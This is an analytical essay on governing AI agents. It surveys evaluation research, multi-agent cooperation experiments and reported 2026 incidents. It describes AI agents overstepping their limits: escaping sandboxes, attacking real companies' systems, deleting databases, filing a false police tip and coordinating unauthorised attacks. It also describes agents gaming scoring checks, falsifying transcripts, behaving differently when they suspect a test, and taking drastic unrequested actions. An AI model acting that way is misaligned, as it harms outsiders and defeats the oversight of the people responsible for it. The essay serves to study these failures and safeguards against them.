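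Inspection can sometimes uncover a model's hidden objective. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue one and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed. That is encouraging for rivals who give each other full access, though a great power with years to prepare could probably hide a model's loyalty better than Anthropic hid this objective.

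The councils would still have to confirm that the AI guarding the reservoir is the model they inspected. They could compare the models' digital fingerprints and put both sides' seals on the machine. Alternatively, they could run one copy on the hill's hardware and another on the valley's and investigate whenever their outputs differ, so that each side has to trust only its own equipment.

A guard that rivals build together is easier to check, because neither side has secrets in it to protect. Neyman's watchman would also inspect the AIs that countries build for themselves, which contain those countries' most valuable secrets. To protect them, the sealed box would have to examine an entire AI and reveal only whether it is dangerous, and nobody yet knows how to build one that can.

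### Testing what an agent does

A behavioural test gives an agent a chance to exceed its authority and records whether the agent does so. Anthropic ran one on its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that is supposed to contain everything the model may use. The test counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Help Net Security reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

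| Model | Scenarios in which it used something from outside |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to about 3% suggests that developers can teach models to respect limits much better than they used to. The difference between the last two models is too small to mean much, because even with 1,000 scenarios, chance alone could move either figure by about one percentage point.

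A rate of 3.1% would still be high for a guard. If it faced 100 such temptations, each with the same independent risk, the chance of it overstepping at least once would be about 96%. Everyday work presumably offers fewer temptations than a test designed to provide them, so the real risk per task should be lower, but it can't be calculated from these figures.

Tests are also poor at ruling out rare disasters. If an agent passes n independent tests without failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean tests show a rate below about 0.3%. To show the failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵ that Forethought's watchmen might need, testers would have to run about 3 × 10¹⁵ tests without failure.

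### When the agent suspects a test

These calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it does outside one. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

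Suppose a model never oversteps when it suspects a test and oversteps at a rate r when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will measure a rate of 0.04 × r. A measured rate of 3.1% would then mean that r is about 78%. This is the worst case, and it combines figures from two different sets of tests. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing so or changing what it does. If suspicion makes no difference, the true rate is 3.1%, and the test results look the same as in the worst case.

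There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that it misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Moon and Varshney cite experiments with "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately given a hidden bad behaviour. The behaviour survived standard safety training because the models could tell training from real use.

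It might even be useful for the guard to always suspect that the councils are testing it, because it would then have a reason to behave well every day. The councils could encourage this suspicion with surprise drills, using a harmless dye that the water sensors cannot distinguish from poison. After enough drills, they would know a fair amount about how the guard responds to poison, but much less about how it would behave if it became certain that neither council could switch it off. They cannot stage that situation convincingly without giving up the switch.

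## Experiments with AI agents that have no government over them

Drills like these test one guard at a time. Researchers have also put groups of AI agents in small artificial worlds with no ruler, to see whether the agents share, fight, punish each other or put somebody in charge. The councils would want to know how much order agents can keep without an enforcer, and what they do with enforcement powers.

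### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one language model fish in the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately decides how much to catch, and then they all see what everyone took and can talk about it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, but if fewer than five tons are left they die out. The agents can therefore take 50 tons a month, or ten each, indefinitely. If each tries to take 12, the lake is empty in the third month. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

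The experiments tested 15 models, with five runs of up to 12 months in each version. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the whole year in 8 of its 15 runs, and most of the others never did. Agents overused the resource less when they could talk to each other. They also did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

These agents have roughly the two lowest powers on the reservoir's ladder, because they can observe each other's catches and complain about them but cannot stop anyone. Piatti and colleagues tested how well those powers work against a party that doesn't want to cooperate. Four GPT-4o agents fished for three months, and then a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everybody else's welfare. In one run the others talked it into taking less. But the resource lasted the year in only 5 of 15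 runs, three fewer than without the newcomer, and the catches became much less equal. The drop of three runs could be luck, but the average survival time also fell, from 9.3 months to 6.6.

Most of the original failures in GovSim happened because agents could not work out the long-term effects of their catches. Models in 2026 reason far better than those of 2024, so the survival rates are probably a poor guide to how newer ones would do. A greedy newcomer is a more lasting problem, because better reasoning will not make it less greedy and warnings alone will not stop it.

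*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to a shared-resource simulation. Candidates drafted policies for managing the resource and the other agents voted. Agents that aimed to maximise the group's reward won most often. This is mildly encouraging, but the researchers had assigned the candidates' characters, and a candidate that wanted power for itself might learn to write a generous policy.

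### Submitting to a ruler

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI agents would move from war to accepting a sovereign, as Hobbes described. Nine agents each started with two units of food and ten of land, and could farm, trade, rob each other or give in to a stronger agent. The software gave each agent random levels of aggression, greed and strength, and a memory of the last 30 events that involved it. The prompts described a need for survival and pleasure, a desire for peace, and a hope for status. At first the agents robbed each other. Later they formed alliances in exchange for protection, and eventually they all accepted one agent as an absolute ruler.

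This supports Hobbes less than it seems to. Dai and colleagues say they chose the ranges for the agents' traits partly so that the simulation would keep moving towards social order. The prompts gave the agents a desire for peace, and any large language model has been trained on many summaries of *Leviathan*. The experiment shows that agents can act out Hobbes's story, but not that they would arrive at it under other conditions.

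The design also kept the agents fairly equal in strength, so that none would dominate too early. Like Hobbes's account, the experiment therefore does not cover a guard stronger than everyone else. The result also does not favour a narrow mandate, because the agents gave their ruler far more than the power to stop robberies.

### Choosing to live with punishment

The best experimental argument for enforcement powers comes from a study of people. In 2006 the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach put 84 volunteers into groups of 12 for 30 rounds. In each round everyone chose between two communities, one of which let its members punish and reward each other. Each person then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to their community's pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members, regardless of how much each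 had contributed. In a community of 12, a contributor gets back only about 0.13 tokens for each token they put in. A selfish member therefore contributes nothing, although everyone earns more if everyone contributes.

In one of the two communities, members could see the contributions and then spend one token to take three from somebody or to give somebody one. Most people avoided this punishing community at first, according to Henrich's (2006) commentary on the experiment. But contributions fell in the other community because of free-riders, while in the punishing community a few members spent tokens to punish free-riders and contributions rose. People noticed the difference in earnings and moved. By the last round, 93% of them were in the punishing community, where they gave an average of 19.3 tokens out of 20. Those in the other community gave an average of 3.2.

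*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. The results met all its criteria in five laboratories and pointed the same way, more weakly, in Oxford and Warsaw. So people without a ruler seem to choose enforcement once they have seen both alternatives. But unlike the herders at the reservoir, they could leave whenever they liked, and the members shared the power to punish instead of giving it to one guard.

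In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the same choice to groups of seven AI agents for 15 rounds, without conversation. They ran each model five times, except o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, which they ran once each. The human figure for the share choosing punishment is from the end of the game.

| Participants | Share choosing the punishing community | Average contribution out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
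|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 | 92.9% | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, low | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Llama's agents gave as much as people did, but they reached that level almost entirely by rewarding each other. Rewards are a fragile way to keep order. In a group of seven, an agent that gives nothing instead of 20 tokens gains 20 − (20 × 1.6 / 7), or about 15.4. The six others can wipe out that gain by spending one token each on punishment, which takes 18 from the free-rider. If the threat alone is enough, they spend nothing. To match this with rewards, they would have to give every contributor more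 than 15 tokens in every round. A greedy newcomer like the one in GovSim could turn down anything smaller and still come out ahead.

The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before answering, mostly contributed less. Some of o1-mini's agents explained that giving nothing would maximise their own payoff, which is true for a single round but very harmful to the group. o3-mini at its medium setting always joined the punishing community but still gave only about half its tokens, so an enforcement system alone did not produce cooperation. These results come from very few runs of early reasoning models, and the newest models may behave differently.

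### Agents that punish badly

Three studies from 2026 leave out the choice of community and give agents the power to punish. In Bin Tareaf (2026), *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, four agents play ten rounds of a similar game, using small open models that run on one graphics card. Adding punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by about half of what the agents had. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished anybody, and their contributions did not change.

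In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents punished the wrong targets, and punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size. The agents were not taking revenge, since being punished in one round hardly predicted punishing others in the next. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" did not explain the pattern either. But *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports a case in which punishment worked much as it does with people. After some initial punishment, the agents kept contributing more without further penalties.

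These mixed results are a reason for caution about the fifth rung of the ladder. The threat of punishment works in these games because people mostly punish those who give least. If a guard sometimes fined a settlement that was keeping to its share, both settlements would have less reason to keep to theirs. Before the councils let their guard cut anyone's ration, they would need to see that it picks the right offender, which a test of whether it can close a gate would not show.

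### One agent for everyone or one each

The agents in these games act for themselves. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had agents represent users, which is closer to the reservoir case. They wrote 77 scenarios in which users' requests compete for something limited: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a shared order or booking, or time before a software release. In each scenario, they compared a "coordinator", one agent that serves everybody, with a team of agents that each serve one user and can message each other. They tested up to five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, usually with 20 runs per arrangement in each scenario.

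The coordinator usually did better than the team. With the computing budget, an Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while an Opus 5 team achieved 30%. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

This looks like an argument for a wide mandate, with one AI that runs everything for everyone. But the coordinator also had every request in front of it, and the researchers found that much smaller changes could close the gap:

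- In the computing task, they added a lead to the Claude teams. Even a lead that could only give advice improved the results at every team size.
- In the release task, the Opus 5 team achieved 81% of the best plan's value and the coordinator 92%. With a lead and a known order of priority, the team reached 97%, and Opus 5 agents who knew the order did about as well without the lead.
- In the clinic, clearer rules about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.
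- For shared orders and bookings, the researchers reran cases in which the team had ignored a user's request. A plain rerun with Opus 5 put 45.5% of them right. Letting only a lead complete the order put 47.4% right, and software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages put 73.1% right.

The last comparison is the most relevant to how much power to give an agent, because a narrow block helped far more than a transfer of authority. In Locke's terms, the release team lacked a known law but hardly needed anyone to enforce one.

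But someone with authority over the agents had to supply these remedies. A release manager set the order of priority, and whoever ran the ordering system could install the block. The hill and the valley would first have to agree on who gets priority for water in a drought. The scores also measure total value as the researchers defined it, so they cannot show whether a user who lost out would accept the result. Paliskara and colleagues warn against assuming a lead or shared guidance exists where agents happen to meet.

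### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Agents can also neglect safety when they all work for the same side. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating 27 of the 28 sick patients in a test group of 100, and nobody else, would cost $1,445 on average. The agents therefore had to choose between saving more patients and meeting the cost limit.

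Over about 30 runs of each arrangement, teams generally chose money more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Sonnet 4.6 it was only one point lower. In a second task, which set popularity against misinformation in a news feed, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of the five models. How safely a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how safely it will behave in a team.

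The researchers found a plausible cause in the records of the sepsis runs. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, and when they saw that it would miss sick patients, they were more likely to leave the problem to someone else. These habits statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents, but much less in the news task.

Group chat, peer review among the agents, and telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. The dependable remedy was for the manager to both write down the safety requirements and name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Either measure alone worked only with some models. In a further test on business proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect with Claude Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap.

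This counts against a Lockean arrangement in which everybody may enforce the rules, since little got done about a duty that all eight agents shared. It also counts against Neyman's idea of dividing a watchman's job among specialised AIs, unless one of them is responsible for the whole job. The safety lead had a very wide choice of means for pursuing a narrow purpose. That combination may suit a protective mandate, but it is easier to accept in an office where everyone has the same employer. A lead that could alter anything on the valley's computers would alarm people in the valley, however narrow its purpose. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models, so the remedy may not work for other models.

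### Agents that appoint themselves

In all these experiments, someone gave the agents their powers. An agent might also decide for itself that it should enforce a rule. Anthropic described such behaviour in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its published report on tests of the new model.

In one test, Opus 4 managed information for a fictional drug company, with instructions to "act boldly in service of your values". While answering a loosely related question, it found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious side effects from regulators. Before the user could intervene, it emailed a summary to the US drug regulator and a government inspector, with copies to the securities regulator and a news organisation. In similar tests it also locked users out of systems. It frequently took such actions when the wrongdoing was extreme, it had access to a command line, and its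 instructions encouraged initiative. Gentler instructions led to similar but somewhat milder actions.

Anthropic also searched 414 automated test conversations for drastic actions that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 with Opus 4, 45 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 with Sonnet 3.5 and 36 with Sonnet 4. Many of the conversations involved deliberately strange situations, so these figures do not measure how often such actions occur in ordinary use. Chance could explain some of the difference between models. Opus 4 stood out because its actions were often more extreme.

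Reporting a crime takes less authority than punishing one, and many people would want a human employee to report it. The company thought such intervention might be appropriate in principle but warned that it could misfire when an agent has incomplete or misleading information. That risk is greater between rivals, because one side can plant evidence against the other. If the hill people knew that the guard would report a poisoner to everyone it could reach, they could hide a barrel in the valley's storehouse and let the guard find it.

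Anthropic's constitution for Claude now discourages drastic action of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. That overall judgement covers many kinds of behaviour and doesn't give a rate for unrequested reporting.

*Worse Together* gives 2026 figures for how often agents sharing a computing budget stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Another AI model judged whether there was consent, and nobody checked its judgements against a person's, but the gap is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference between the models. If so, developers can train this kind of overreach out of a model.

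Runs in which agents interfered with each other usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario in which they didn't. An agent that learns from total results could therefore learn to take powers nobody gave it, and its makers might be pleased with its scores. At the reservoir, the guard might save the most water by shutting off whichever settlement it thought was wasting it. To keep the mandate narrow, the councils would have to count such an act as a failure even if it saved water.

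### What the games leave out

Small changes can greatly alter the results of these games. Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which a prompt listed two actions, without changing a word or a payoff, and one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Across 9,115 runs with 12 models, he found no result he considered safe to apply to people. Five runs of a game are also very few, since even if all five succeed, the result is compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

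More runs and better models would fix some of these problems, but they would not change the balance of power between the agents. Most of the agents in these experiments have about the same abilities as their neighbours, and often they are copies of the same model. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that earlier designs never gave one agent the formal right to take everything left in a shared pool, and introduces a game that does. Even in that game, the privileged agent cannot stop the others from taking their turns or prevent the researchers from ending the game.

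The software that runs a game is a kind of government. In GovSim it accurately counts the fish and reports every catch. In the punishment games it collects fines that nobody can refuse to pay. *Bias Cascade* describes rules that let agents submit only valid actions and prevent them from altering resources directly. Such rules make an experiment fair, but they also decide in advance what two hostile settlements would fight about, such as who measures the water and whether a fine is binding.

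A superintelligent guard would be more like this software than like any of the players. It would measure the water, decide which actions go through and collect the fines, and unlike the software, it could change the rules. A study of how players treat each other gives little evidence about how such a guard would behave. A game in which one agent controls everything the others see and do would be worth trying, although the researchers would keep the off switch, as the councils do in their drills.

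## Deployed agents that exceeded their authority

The agents in those games could make only the moves that the software allowed. During 2026, other agents reached the real computers of companies and governments that had never agreed to deal with them. Developers were testing most of these agents, often without the safeguards that released products have, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent misbehaves. But the owners of the computers were still in much the same position as the herders at the reservoir.

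In some cases, the written limit on the agent was missing or unclear, and in others it was clear but nothing enforced it. In one case, agents also took on roles that nobody had given them.

### Missing and unclear limits

In September, Meta's AI agent Muse handled the sale of a keyboard for the technology reviewer Matt Robb. It accepted an offer of $600 and gave the buyer Robb's address for the pickup. Mint reports that Robb had set a permission to "Always" and thought Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer. Meta replied that Muse had not breached any privacy controls, and promised a clearer permission prompt.

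Muse stayed within its technical permissions but did more than its principal intended. The buyer could not have known this, and neither could the mechanic who sold the reservoir guard its spare parts. Muse would probably have avoided the problem if it had asked Robb separately about the price and the address, which would have taken a couple of extra taps.

A gap in a longer list of rules led to the false tip to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages for Anthropic. One page described an unsolved murder and had a tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

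An Anthropic model submitted false information about an unsolved murder. According to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, its instructions told it not to log in, open accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything that could have destructive consequences, but did not expressly forbid submitting forms. A false lead in a murder case could be destructive, since it might send detectives after an innocent person, but the model had to infer that. Anthropic thought the model was producing sample text, not trying to deceive anyone.

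The tip did no known harm. Police found it marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic ended the testing process that produced the tip and added a check to future tests.

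A gap in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests did more damage. These were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told the models that they had no internet access but set no limit on where they could look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, they did have access. Three models got into real systems:

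- Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to reach more of that company's systems.
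- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found these break-ins in July by searching the records of 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. The two companies Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. A fourth case, from January, came to light in September. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible, then tried eight times to quit and couldn't. It then attacked an outsider's machine and viewed one person's private information.

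Anthropic now asks its outside testers to state in every prompt what is in and out of scope, and does the same itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that limits should be written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). The same distinction is useful when writing a mandate. If the councils write only that nobody lives on the far shore, and the guard finds herders there, it has no instruction about what it may do to them.

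A narrower and clearer mandate would probably have prevented most of these cases. It is less clear that it would have stopped Opus 4.7, which kept going after it recognised that it was attacking a real company. Anthropic blames some of the behaviour on the models themselves, which were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task and explained away evidence that their targets were real.

### Clear limits that nothing enforced

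In June, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI says its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it got into the non-public part of a service that reports statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

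According to OpenAI's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands there, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote its own files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. The company's models had also accessed systems at three other Australian public bodies, though the material at one appears to have been public.

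This agent only had to find a spending figure, but its narrow purpose did not restrain the means it used. A protective mandate with a short list of harms could fail in the same way, so the councils would have to limit the guard's actions as well as its purpose.

OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead, so the models cannot reach the government server behind those pages. This restriction applies the principle of least privilege, and it would have prevented the breach even if the model had ignored every instruction. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and paused training and testing with tools for its most capable models.

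Australia's government had to rely on OpenAI to find out what had happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI sent its first message at 2.42 in the morning to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff noticed it the following afternoon. The message said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. It took nine days to inform the Prime Minister's office. Eighteen days after its first message, OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its fuller account now included access to credentials.

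Anthropic's October report described several smaller cases with the same pattern. One research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real one. In another test, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. That makes it less certain that a written ban on sending forms would have stopped the same model in Philadelphia.

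When Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's calculation tool, it ran commands on the university's server to finish the job. Mythos 5 obtained public data without paying the fees two government bodies charge for it. Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

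Anthropic calls most of this "persistence": when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Training may well be part of the cause. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. No released model that Anthropic tested in the same simulations went as far.

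Anthropic has now cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations and added software that blocks this kind of behaviour. The software stopped every case in the report when Anthropic tested it, according to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). But its engineers already knew about those cases, so the test is weaker evidence that the software will stop new ones.

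Unenforced limits also cause trouble in ordinary use. In April, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 misunderstood a routine task and deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage that also disrupted the platform's customers. In July, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted his live database when he only wanted data for a test. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards.

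Nobody had asked either agent to delete live data, so narrower permissions would have helped far more than narrower instructions. An agent that can read a database but not erase it can misunderstand its task without deleting the data.

### Roles nobody assigned

The most serious incident of the year began in July with another cybersecurity test. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a flag, working alone in a sandbox without internet access. Some found ways to exchange messages and get onto the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

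The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal.

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

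One agent made itself the main coordinator. While it was active, it handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and other agents passed parts of their assignments on. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents also developed rules for stopping or vetoing each other's plans. This is close to what Sunehag warned about, a society of agents creating commitments that no user assigned.

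Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent, which called the attack "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the board, and then treated the message as authorisation. In Bucci and Lu's terms, the fellow agent could not grant that authority because it did not have it.

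Other agents refused to take part. A few also took destructive action to stop others from moving private data. Most people would sympathise with these few, but they too had taken on a role that nobody gave them. A Claude model did much the same in a test when it reported a fictional drug company to the authorities.

The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they thought the scoring software would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

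Impossible tasks contributed heavily to the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This should worry anyone who wants a guard to prevent every poisoning, because no guard can be certain of doing that, and one that never gives up will always have a reason to look for more information, access and help. The mandate therefore has to specify when the guard has done enough, even if this occasionally results in a disaster.

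Better enforcement of the agents' mandate might have prevented this incident. A narrower mandate would not have, because almost everything the agents did was already outside the one they had. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but no such monitoring covered these tests. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software used in the released ChatGPT made a model's attempts to break into infrastructure over 100 times rarer in some cases.

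OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what this meant. Their repairs happened to erase the board, but the agents built another within days.

OpenAI has isolated its sandboxes more strictly and requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

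### How long outsiders waited

In several of these cases, the people affected found out only when the developer told them.

| Outsider | Agent acted | Developer found out | Developer told them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia, which runs the Medicare service | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Companies in Anthropic's security tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
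| Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July |

Services Australia waited 83 days and the Philadelphia police waited 81, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alarm went off.

These delays matter for a guard with two principals. If one of its copies shut the valley's gate for an hour without permission and the councils learned of it 80 days later, they would have trouble working out why, and the guard might have done it many times since. The herders would find out only if the councils told them. According to The Insider, after Anthropic's October report the Trump administration required AI companies to remedy such incidents and notify those affected. In a place with no settled governance, nobody could impose that duty on outsiders' behalf.

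### Counting the incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. By May 2026, before the summer's break-ins, it included 44 cases. It excludes honest misunderstandings, so the Muse sale would not qualify.

| Source of the cases | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' abilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
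| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

Anthropic's reports supply nearly half the cases, but that doesn't show that its models misbehave more than others. A company that looks hard and publishes what it finds will contribute more cases than one that does neither. METR chose its 18 cases as the most interesting of a larger number, and it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. It warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

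In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overstepped and tried to hide something. METR found none in which an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the list could only include cases that someone had caught. The finding also seems out of date, because investigators at Hugging Face found that agents there had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

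The larger problem is that nobody knows how many tasks the agents did, so we can't tell whether 44 incidents is many or few. A rare exception is Anthropic, which searched its security tests and found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Even this rate applies only to models that were told to break into something, so it can't be used for an agent that books hotels or guards a reservoir.

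In August 2026, Enterprise Management Associates published a survey of 202 security and technology leaders whose organisations were using or considering AI agents. According to IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope. Of those, 29.2% reported a measurable effect on the business, such as exposed data or lost money. That is about 38 organisations, or 19% of the sample.

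Cequence Security, a security vendor, commissioned the survey and has an interest in alarming results. The answers also depend on what each person counted as out of scope, which could range from opening an unnecessary file to wiping a database. Some respondents may not have reported embarrassing failures, and others won't have known about theirs. Companies that watch their agents closely will notice more problems, so they may look worse than careless companies.

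The 65% also can't be converted into a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents were given. If such actions happen at random and equally often at every company, 65% implies an average of about one per company. That would be a very poor record if each company gave its agents 100 tasks, but an excellent one if each gave them ten million.

The survey's figures on permissions are probably more useful. Only 34.2% of the organisations checked an agent's authority when it tried to act, and 21.3% relied on standing permissions. The survey report attributes the out-of-scope actions to a growing gap between what agents are allowed to do and what they need to do. That is plausible, but a single survey can't establish it, because companies with looser permissions may also run more agents. While 48.5% of the organisations were very confident that their agents had no more access than they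 needed, only 32.7% said they granted access on that basis. At least 15% were therefore very confident even though they didn't report limiting access in this way.
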